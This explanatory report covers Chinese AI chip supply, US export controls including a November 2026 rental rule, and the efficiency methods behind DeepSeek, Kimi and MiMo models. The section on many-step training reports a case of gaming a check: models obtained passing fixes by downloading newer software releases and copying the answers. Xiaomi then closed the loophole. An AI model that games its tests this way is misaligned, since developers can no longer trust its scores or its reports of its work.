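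The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's shipments in early 2026 suggest that two million is optimistic. American officials, however, have underestimated Huawei's production. City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China*, from 2025, cites a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei's manufacturer could produce only 200,000 of the 910C. Huawei shipped nearly three times that many AI chips of all kinds in the first six months of 2026.

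Huawei's individual chips are weaker too. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, is still less powerful than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

### What limits Chinese chipmaking

Huawei designs its processors but relies on SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer, to make them. SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre process, several generations behind the best factories in Taiwan. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area, so a chip can do more work with the same electricity. To print the finest patterns, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose each layer several times, which takes longer and creates more defects.

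Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. The United States placed export controls on HBM in December 2024, according to an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only one in five of the stacks it makes is usable. Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the main obstacle to higher Chinese chip production, according to ServerNews.

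Developers also have to rewrite software for Chinese chips, because most AI programs rely on Nvidia's software and each Chinese chipmaker has its own replacement. Reliability is another problem, because a training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that defects and the spread of chips across many developers made large-scale training on Chinese hardware much harder but not impossible.

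Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation, and that the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

Gul reports that Meituan, the food delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, without any from Nvidia. If so, Chinese hardware can already support a complete training run. Gul also notes that LongCat soon reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. However, that ranking is based on use, which depends on price as well as quality.

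The evidence about DeepSeek is less specific. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who says that DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to build systems based on Ascend chips. Developers can use such chips only to run finished models, so this doesn't show that either company has trained a whole model on Ascend. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

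### The rule of 19 November 2026

A new American rule restricts the rental of computing power above a fairly low limit. Earlier controls applied mainly to shipments of chips. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around those controls.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute in total. The rule counts any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is based, and it also applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings (National Law Review, 2026).

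An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so about 760 chips reach the limit of 12,000,000. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* rounds this to 750. A newer B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so roughly 300 of them reach the limit. By comparison, Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle.

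Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Operators that start serving such customers later need permission too, even if their chips were installed long before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments are open to legal challenge.

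Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because American officials consider the risk of smuggling high. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

The rule also affects some Chinese-designed chips. Companies such as ByteDance and Baidu design chips that foreign factories make, and the rule removes ways for those factories to certify that a design does not need a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have paused some shipments.

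How much compute the rule removes will depend on enforcement. The rule exempts data centres that Chinese companies use exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A broad reading of the exemption could therefore leave much of the rented compute available. The rule also does not yet cover data centres in the United States. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group says a middle path is more likely than either strict enforcement or deal-making with China.

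ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every 10 per cent of rented compute the rule stops will delay Chinese developers in reaching a given level of compute by slightly more than a month. Stopping half of it would therefore delay them by five or six months. The delay in the models themselves would probably be shorter.

### First effects on Chinese developers

Tencent and Alibaba have discussed the shortage publicly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. In early November, before the rule appeared, Oracle had cancelled its deal with Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. Hindustan Times expects Alibaba to train its Qwen models increasingly on T-Head chips.

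The evidence about Moonshot and Z.ai comes from unnamed sources. One person told Reuters that Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. If Moonshot lost all access to those providers, the time between its major models could grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has also looked for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' sources.

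Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, two people told Reuters. One of them partly blamed American defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, so the rule did not cause the initial delay. Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

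These forecasts assume that developers will find no substitute. A Chinese consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen might rent chips for them in Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. But Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track where its chips are, which may make smuggling harder.

### Money

Chinese companies would have fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly for AI, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The American total is 7.5 times as large. If the American advantage in training compute is really 16 times, Chinese companies also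 get less compute per dollar, as one would expect when they cannot freely buy the best chips. The comparison is rough because the investment figures cover one year's spending, while the 16-fold figure covers the compute available for training.

Sales are even more unequal. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are not profitable and need to release new models regularly to attract investors, so a six-month delay could lose them funding.

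The Chinese state gives developers some help with computing power. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network for sharing compute, but finds that the state has allocated chips inefficiently. City Journal reports that the state-owned Bank of China pledged a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance computing centres. State money could narrow the difference in spending, but it can't be used to buy chips that are barred from sale to China.

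### Do export controls slow China down or make it self-sufficient?

Supporters of the controls point to the shortage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, and that Beijing launched its main chip-independence programmes years before the controls began. Anthropic has a commercial reason to support the controls because it competes with Chinese developers. But Tencent and Alibaba have also told their investors that they lack compute, and they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

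Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls forced his company to give up a 50-billion-dollar market to Huawei. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but IDC's figures partly support him. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 per cent in a year, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks grew. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains that such a market matters because steady demand lets manufacturers cut costs and pay for research.

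But Chinese chipmakers can have a high market share without supplying many chips. If imports stopped, they would have the whole market, and Chinese developers would have fewer chips. American policy is only partly responsible for Nvidia's losses, since Beijing has itself kept out the H200. That decision suggests Chinese officials would protect Huawei from competition even if Washington allowed every sale.

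The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but that moving to domestic hardware could make China less vulnerable later. How soon that happens depends mostly on whether SMIC and CXMT can replace the foreign tools and memory they lack. Until then, Chinese developers have to train with much less compute than their American rivals.

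## How do Chinese developers train strong models with less computing power?

Chinese developers save computing power mainly by sending each word fragment through only a small part of a model, storing numbers in fewer bits, and reducing the time chips sit idle waiting for data. They describe these methods in public technical reports, but the savings are harder to check because most of the figures come from the developers.

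### DeepSeek-V3 and its experts

The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and soon afterwards developed into R1. The leading Chinese models of 2026 still share much of its design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company trained the model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed for China with slower connections between chips.

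DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Like other language models, it is built from layers, each with an attention part, which gathers information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each fragment of text separately. The feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters, and an ordinary model uses all of them for every fragment. DeepSeek divided nearly every feed-forward part into 256 small networks, called experts, and added one more expert that processes every fragment. For each fragment, a router scores the 256 experts and picks the eight highest-scoring. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, on any one fragment.

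A rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per active parameter per fragment: two to calculate the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameter. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the total was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters on every fragment, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. The real saving is smaller, because an ordinary model of that size would probably have been better than DeepSeek-V3. The fair comparison is with a smaller ordinary model of the same quality.

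A mixture of experts can also waste computing power. If the router sends most fragments to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts are overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training goal, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

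### A smaller memory for attention

When a model writes text, its attention layers use information about every earlier token (a word or part of a word). The computer stores this information as lists of numbers, called keys and values, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. These lists take up more memory as the text gets longer and can fill a chip's memory.

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which search the text in parallel. In the standard design, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every fragment of text, which adds up to 128 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per fragment in each layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, instead stores 64 numbers that record the fragment's position and a compressed list of 512 numbers from which the computer can recover the keys and values of all the heads. That makes 576 numbers, or 57 times fewer.

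The difference matters most for long texts. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a conversation of 100,000 fragments needs about 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 400. An H800 has 80 gigabytes.

By 2024, few large models still used the full standard design, because developers had already found ways for heads to share keys and values. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a more modest saving of up to 93.3 per cent, or a factor of about 15. DeepSeek originally measured that figure against one of its own earlier models, which already shared keys and values between heads.

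### Eight-bit numbers and slow connections

Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors are larger.

DeepSeek reduced the errors by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Suppose most numbers in a table lie between −1 and 1 but one of them is 1,000. If the whole table shares a scale that reaches 1,000, the smallest numbers round to zero. If every 128 numbers have their own scale, only the group with the outlier suffers. (For parameters, DeepSeek used blocks of 128 by 128.)

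Another problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up thousands of products in 8-bit mode. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this led to errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore moved the total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also kept higher precision for sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router. In trials with two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in 16-bit training.

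The slow connections between chips were the other obstacle. DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread across many chips, so fragments of text constantly have to travel between them. Chips in the same server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes a second, but chips in different servers did so at only 50. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

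DeepSeek's solution was to process two batches of text at once, so that each chip calculates with one batch while the other's data travels. It also reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for communication and sent each fragment of text to at most four servers. It reports that, with these measures, nearly all communication took place while the chips were calculating.

### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

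DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. It assumed a rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour:

2.788 million hours × 2 dollars ≈ 5.6 million dollars.

Outsiders cannot inspect DeepSeek's records, but the figures are consistent with each other. If the chips performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each one averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 17 per cent of the maximum 8-bit speed of an H100, which calculates about as fast as an H800. Real training runs always fall well short of the maximum, so the claim would be suspicious if it required the chips to run near full speed.

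The 5.6 million dollars paid for one successful run. DeepSeek states that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, so it leaves out any failed runs. It also excludes salaries. Buying the 2,048 chips would cost far more, 61 million dollars at an illustrative price of 30,000 dollars each, before servers and buildings. The post-training figure is incomplete too, because DeepSeek taught V3 some of its reasoning with answers from an R1 model, and 5,000 chip-hours would hardly have been enough to train that model as well.

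People who compare the 5.6 million dollars with an American company's yearly spending are therefore comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of a whole business. A fair comparison would use the cost of a single American training run, but American companies seldom publish that figure.

### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model using a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

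In reinforcement learning, the computer has to judge whether an answer was better than expected. An older method trains a second large model to predict how well each answer will score, which takes extra memory and compute. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
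3. The computer works out each answer's advantage, which is (score − group mean) / group standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far the scores are spread out.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model answers 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first answer is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the right answer strongly and discourages each wrong one a little.

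If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right, so it has to start with a capable model, which itself takes compute to train.

DeepSeek built an experimental model, R1-Zero, to test how far reinforcement learning could go on its own. It skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. Instead, it took V3 straight after its initial training and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a set format. In a paper published by *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the model answered each question several times and DeepSeek scored only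 the most common answer.

The competition questions had been public since early 2024, so V3 may have seen some of them in its training data. But it would have seen them before the experiment began, and it still got only 15.6 per cent right at the start, so the reinforcement learning must have caused most of the improvement.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on some worked examples before the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, again at rental prices and excluding the cost of V3.

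### The models of 2026

Chinese developers have since built much larger models that activate an even smaller share of their parameters. The table shows how many parameters each model uses to process a fragment.

| Model | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
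| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1,020 | 42 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 | 8 when reading, 16 when writing | 1.4% or 2.9% |

Models now use a smaller share of their parameters for each fragment, but the number they use has mostly risen. Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 did. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion fragments (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The rule of thumb gives 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion fragments, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3. DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to reduce its total compute.

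#### Attention over long texts

A model with ordinary attention processes all the earlier fragments of a text each time it writes a new one, so long texts require a lot of computing power. This has become a bigger problem as people use models for long jobs with many steps, where the model must keep track of files, commands and results.

DeepSeek V4 Pro alternates between two kinds of layer, both of which read summaries of the text plus the latest 128 fragments in full. In one kind, each summary covers four fragments, and a small scoring program selects the best 1,024 summaries for attention to read. In the other, each summary covers 128 fragments, and attention reads every summary. In a text of a million fragments, attention would therefore read 1,024 of 250,000 summaries in one layer and about 7,800 summaries in the next, while ordinary attention would read all million fragments in each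 layer.

DeepSeek calculates that to write each fragment at that length, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations and 10 per cent of the attention memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The savings are much smaller in short texts, where the experts account for most of the operations.

V4.1-Flash reduces the memory further by sharing stored entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main store takes 890 bytes per fragment, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million fragments take 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389. Most of the input also passes through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, so the model uses half as many parameters to read input as to write output.

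Moonshot chose a different method for Kimi K3. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with DeepSeek's latent attention. A Delta Attention layer has a memory of fixed size, however long the text is. For each new fragment, the layer looks up what its memory holds under that fragment's key, compares it with the new value and writes in only the difference. Older information gradually fades. This memory cannot keep every detail, which is presumably why Moonshot kept full attention in about a quarter of the layers.

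Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3's design, together with better data and training recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its predecessor, Kimi K2. Efficiency here means how much a model improves for a given amount of compute, as *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains. The figure combines the effects of several changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

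#### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, long the usual choice, adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own history. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts a whole table of parameters as a unit.

A typical update to such a table consists of a few strong patterns and many weak ones. Muon makes them equally strong, so the model learns rare patterns faster. It writes the update as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the patterns, and replaces it with UVᵀ. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become 1. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek approximates it with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

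Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion fragments of text. *Kimi K2* (2025) argues that good human writing is becoming scarce, so a model needs to learn more from each fragment. Muon sometimes made training unstable, so Moonshot had to add a safeguard called QK-Clip. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4. Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, switched from AdamW to a variant of Muon after pre-training because AdamW became less efficient as batches grew larger.

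#### Four-bit numbers

Developers have also moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers for part of the work. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in four bits and lets the model adapt to the rounding during post-training. DeepSeek says this doesn't yet make the calculations faster, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. For now, it mainly saves memory, which is especially useful to companies short of high-bandwidth memory. Kimi K3 evidently uses a similar format, since its 2.8 trillion parameters fit in a 1.56-terabyte download, or about 4.5 bits each.

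### Practice on jobs with many steps

DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on questions with a single answer. Developers now apply the same method to jobs in which a model uses tools to do things like run programs or search files. Xiaomi's report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes this training in unusual detail.

To create a typical programming task, Xiaomi takes a public software project and undoes a bug fix that its programmers once made. The model receives a description of the bug, explores the files, edits the code and runs it. Automatic tests then score the model on whether its fix works. Programming makes up 68 per cent of the tasks, and the rest include office work, visual design and finding security flaws.

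In each step of reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. The average attempt is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. This training cost 2.6 million dollars, compared with the 10,000 dollars that DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. Generating the attempts accounted for 44 per cent of the cost, adjusting the parameters for 44 per cent and grading for 13 per cent. Because the attempts are so long, a cheaper attention mechanism reduces the cost of training as well as the cost of serving customers.

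Xiaomi uses a slightly modified version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.9. If eight succeed, each gets 0.5 instead of 1. A lone success on a hard task therefore counts about twice as much as a success on a task where half the attempts succeed, rather than four times as much. Xiaomi also discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, since the model can't learn from them.

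Attempts vary greatly in length, so chips would often wait for the slowest one. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous training as one solution, and Xiaomi does something similar. When the system has collected enough finished attempts, it updates the model and lets the unfinished ones continue with the new version. This keeps the chips busy, but part of each long attempt comes from an outdated version of the model, and the software has to correct for that.

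A model can also earn a good score without doing the task. Xiaomi caught its models downloading a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copying the fix. It cut off network access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had another AI agent look for more loopholes until the agent found none. During training, answers confirmed as cheating scored zero. These precautions take work and compute that the cost of a single training run doesn't reflect.

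During reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent. The previous Pro model had scored 19 per cent. Most of the improvement over that model must therefore have come before reinforcement learning, probably from earlier training on recorded examples of tool use.

In Xiaomi's own tests, the finished model scored 71.9 per cent on DeepSWE, close to Claude Opus 5's 74.0. It was slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but well behind on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 34.9 per cent against 49.0, and on ExploitBench, which tests hacking, with 47.9 against 70.0. The lag estimates show a similar pattern, with Chinese models doing best on well-known tests.

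### What have outsiders confirmed?

Other researchers have confirmed that several of these methods work, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed what the training cost. To confirm it, someone would have to repeat a run that costs millions of dollars, using data the developers have not released.

Kimi Delta Attention has one of the clearest outside tests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes trials in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet, a similar method used in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about two to six percentage points. The developer then adopted the method, using one full-attention layer for every three Delta Attention layers, almost the same ratio as in Kimi K3. The trials support the method, but they don't confirm Moonshot's figure of 2.5,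 which covers much more than attention.

Researchers can also run an open-weight model and measure how it behaves. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on two Nvidia chips. The model answered 79.1 per cent of the test questions correctly with its sparse attention as designed. Accuracy rose to 82.1 per cent when the model declared which parts of the text it needed and searched only those. The result shows that the design works outside DeepSeek and that others can improve on it. The paper did not test DeepSeek's claim of a 73 per cent saving in operations.

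Adoption by competitors is also evidence that a method works, since a company has little reason to risk an expensive training run on a method it hasn't tested. Moonshot uses DeepSeek's latent attention, DeepSeek uses the optimizer that Moonshot first tried on a trillion-parameter model, and Xiaomi uses DeepSeek's GRPO. Xiaomi has also published training tasks and software so that others can repeat its reinforcement learning on a small scale. Its own trial improved a 9-billion-parameter model, but this was not an independent test.

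Outsiders have checked the quality of the finished models more thoroughly. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57.1, fourth among 580 models and 2.8 points behind the leader. This confirms that Kimi K3 is a strong model, but it doesn't show whether its developer used an efficient method or a great deal of compute.

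### Can efficiency replace compute?

If Chinese developers can keep finding methods that need less computing power, export controls may matter less than their supporters hope. The reports contain some evidence for this. DeepSeek says that before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4 Pro, released five months earlier. By the rule of thumb, V4.1-Flash took 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²⁴, operations to train, less than half as many as V4 Pro. That saving helps as much as more than doubling the company's supply of chips. However, the comparison rests on DeepSeek's own tests, and DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data.

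Anthropic disputes that such gains can make up for a lack of chips, arguing that algorithmic improvements multiply compute rather than substitute for it. For example, if an American developer has 16 times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese developer finds a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient, the American advantage shrinks from 16 times to 6.4 times. If the American developer adopts the same method, the advantage returns to 16 times.

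Chinese developers make this easy by publishing their methods. Some of the ideas have also reached American hardware independently. DeepSeek had to write its own code to give small groups of numbers separate scales, while Nvidia was building support for similar formats into its Blackwell chips, which it cannot freely sell to China.

American companies don't always regain their full lead by adopting Chinese methods. They may already use something as good, in which case they gain nothing by switching and the Chinese developer has only caught up, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. Some Chinese methods also make up for a handicap that American companies never had. For example, hiding communication time behind computation saves more on chips with slow connections. DeepSeek has since tested a refined version of that method on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and reports that it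 made models run at least 1.5 times as fast. Ideas also reach China from abroad. The Muon optimizer came from outside the Chinese companies that now use it, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design builds on earlier work at Google.

Developing new training methods also takes computing power. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, training each once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit precision on about a trillion fragments of text. The larger model probably had about 21 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V2. By a rough count, these trials took about 8 per cent as many operations as the final training run for V3. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and test them on larger models, where some problems first appear.

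DeepSeek had such problems with V4, which needed interventions during training that V3 had not. The training error repeatedly jumped, and the jumps returned even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek eventually found two remedies, one of which slows training by about 20 per cent while it is active, but it says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

Experiments can be smaller than the final model. The trials of Kimi Delta Attention used models with at most 15 billion parameters, about half a per cent of Kimi K3's total. A shortage of chips can also lead researchers to look for savings that richer competitors would not bother with. DeepSeek would have had less reason to reduce the time chips spend communicating if it had been able to buy chips with fast connections.

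Anthropic also claims that an advantage in compute compounds, because more experiments lead to better methods and stronger models help develop their successors. The estimates of the lag up to the autumn of 2026 don't show Chinese models falling steadily further behind, as they should if this effect were already strong. But rented chips and training on the outputs of American models may have hidden the effect, and it could grow as AI does more of the research.

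A large disadvantage in compute may put a developer only months behind. Suppose that the effective compute behind the leading models, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, grows tenfold each year. A developer with a sixteenth as much would then be log₁₀ 16 ≈ 1.2 years behind, or about 14 months. With slower growth, the expected lag would be longer. The measured lag is shorter than 14 months, which may be because developers use better methods, train on other models' outputs, or concentrate their chips on a few large runs.

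Kimi K3's price also suggests that efficiency has limits. Moonshot charges 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot did not offer Kimi K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. A model with 104 billion active parameters is expensive to run. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, adds that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it lacked compute, though this claim comes from a single blog.

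DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the best American models in reasoning by three to six months, less than CAISI's estimate of eight months. Better methods help explain why the lag is months rather than years. They can close it only if Chinese developers, who have fewer chips for testing new ideas, keep finding improvements faster than American companies can copy or match them.

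## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation from American ones?

Chinese developers have probably saved time by training on the outputs of American models, but the evidence does not suggest that most of their progress comes from this. American companies can count how often Chinese developers used their models, but it is much harder to tell how much the collected outputs improved Chinese models.

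### Copying probabilities and copying text

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher has to continue the phrase "take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 60 per cent, "water" 30 and "milk" 10. The developer adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum as small as possible, where q is the probability the student gives each word:

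−(0.6 ln q(food) + 0.3 ln q(water) + 0.1 ln q(milk))

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A real model chooses among many thousands of word fragments, so the student learns a lot from each position in a text.

Companies that sell access to a model usually send back only the text it writes. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples. If the teacher model gives "food" a 60 per cent chance of being the next word and "water" 30 per cent, an outsider who receives "food" doesn't see those probabilities and can only train the student to make "food" more probable. The student can still approach the teacher's probabilities, because a thousand answers would contain "food" about 600 times and "water" about 300 times, but it needs far more examples than if it were trained on the probabilities directly. *Black-Box On-Policy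 Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls training on the probabilities white-box distillation and training on the text alone black-box distillation.

Accusations against Chinese developers concern the second method. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for it, because the student model trains on text that another model wrote.

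### What a student can learn

Written answers are well suited to teaching a model how to approach a task, such as how to lay out an answer or how to use tools to open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, are especially useful. For 17 × 24, the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 show a method that works for other numbers, while the answer 408 alone teaches a model little. American companies therefore try to keep these traces private. OpenAI did not show them by default, Google soon hid Gemini's, and Claude now gives a summary.

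A teacher can also grade a student's answers, which helps with tasks that have no simple right answer.

Knowledge and general ability are harder to pass on through distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an early experiment, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style, but increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement. Distillation now starts from much stronger models and can use detailed reasoning, so the result may understate what it can achieve today. It still suggests that a developer needs a good model to begin with.

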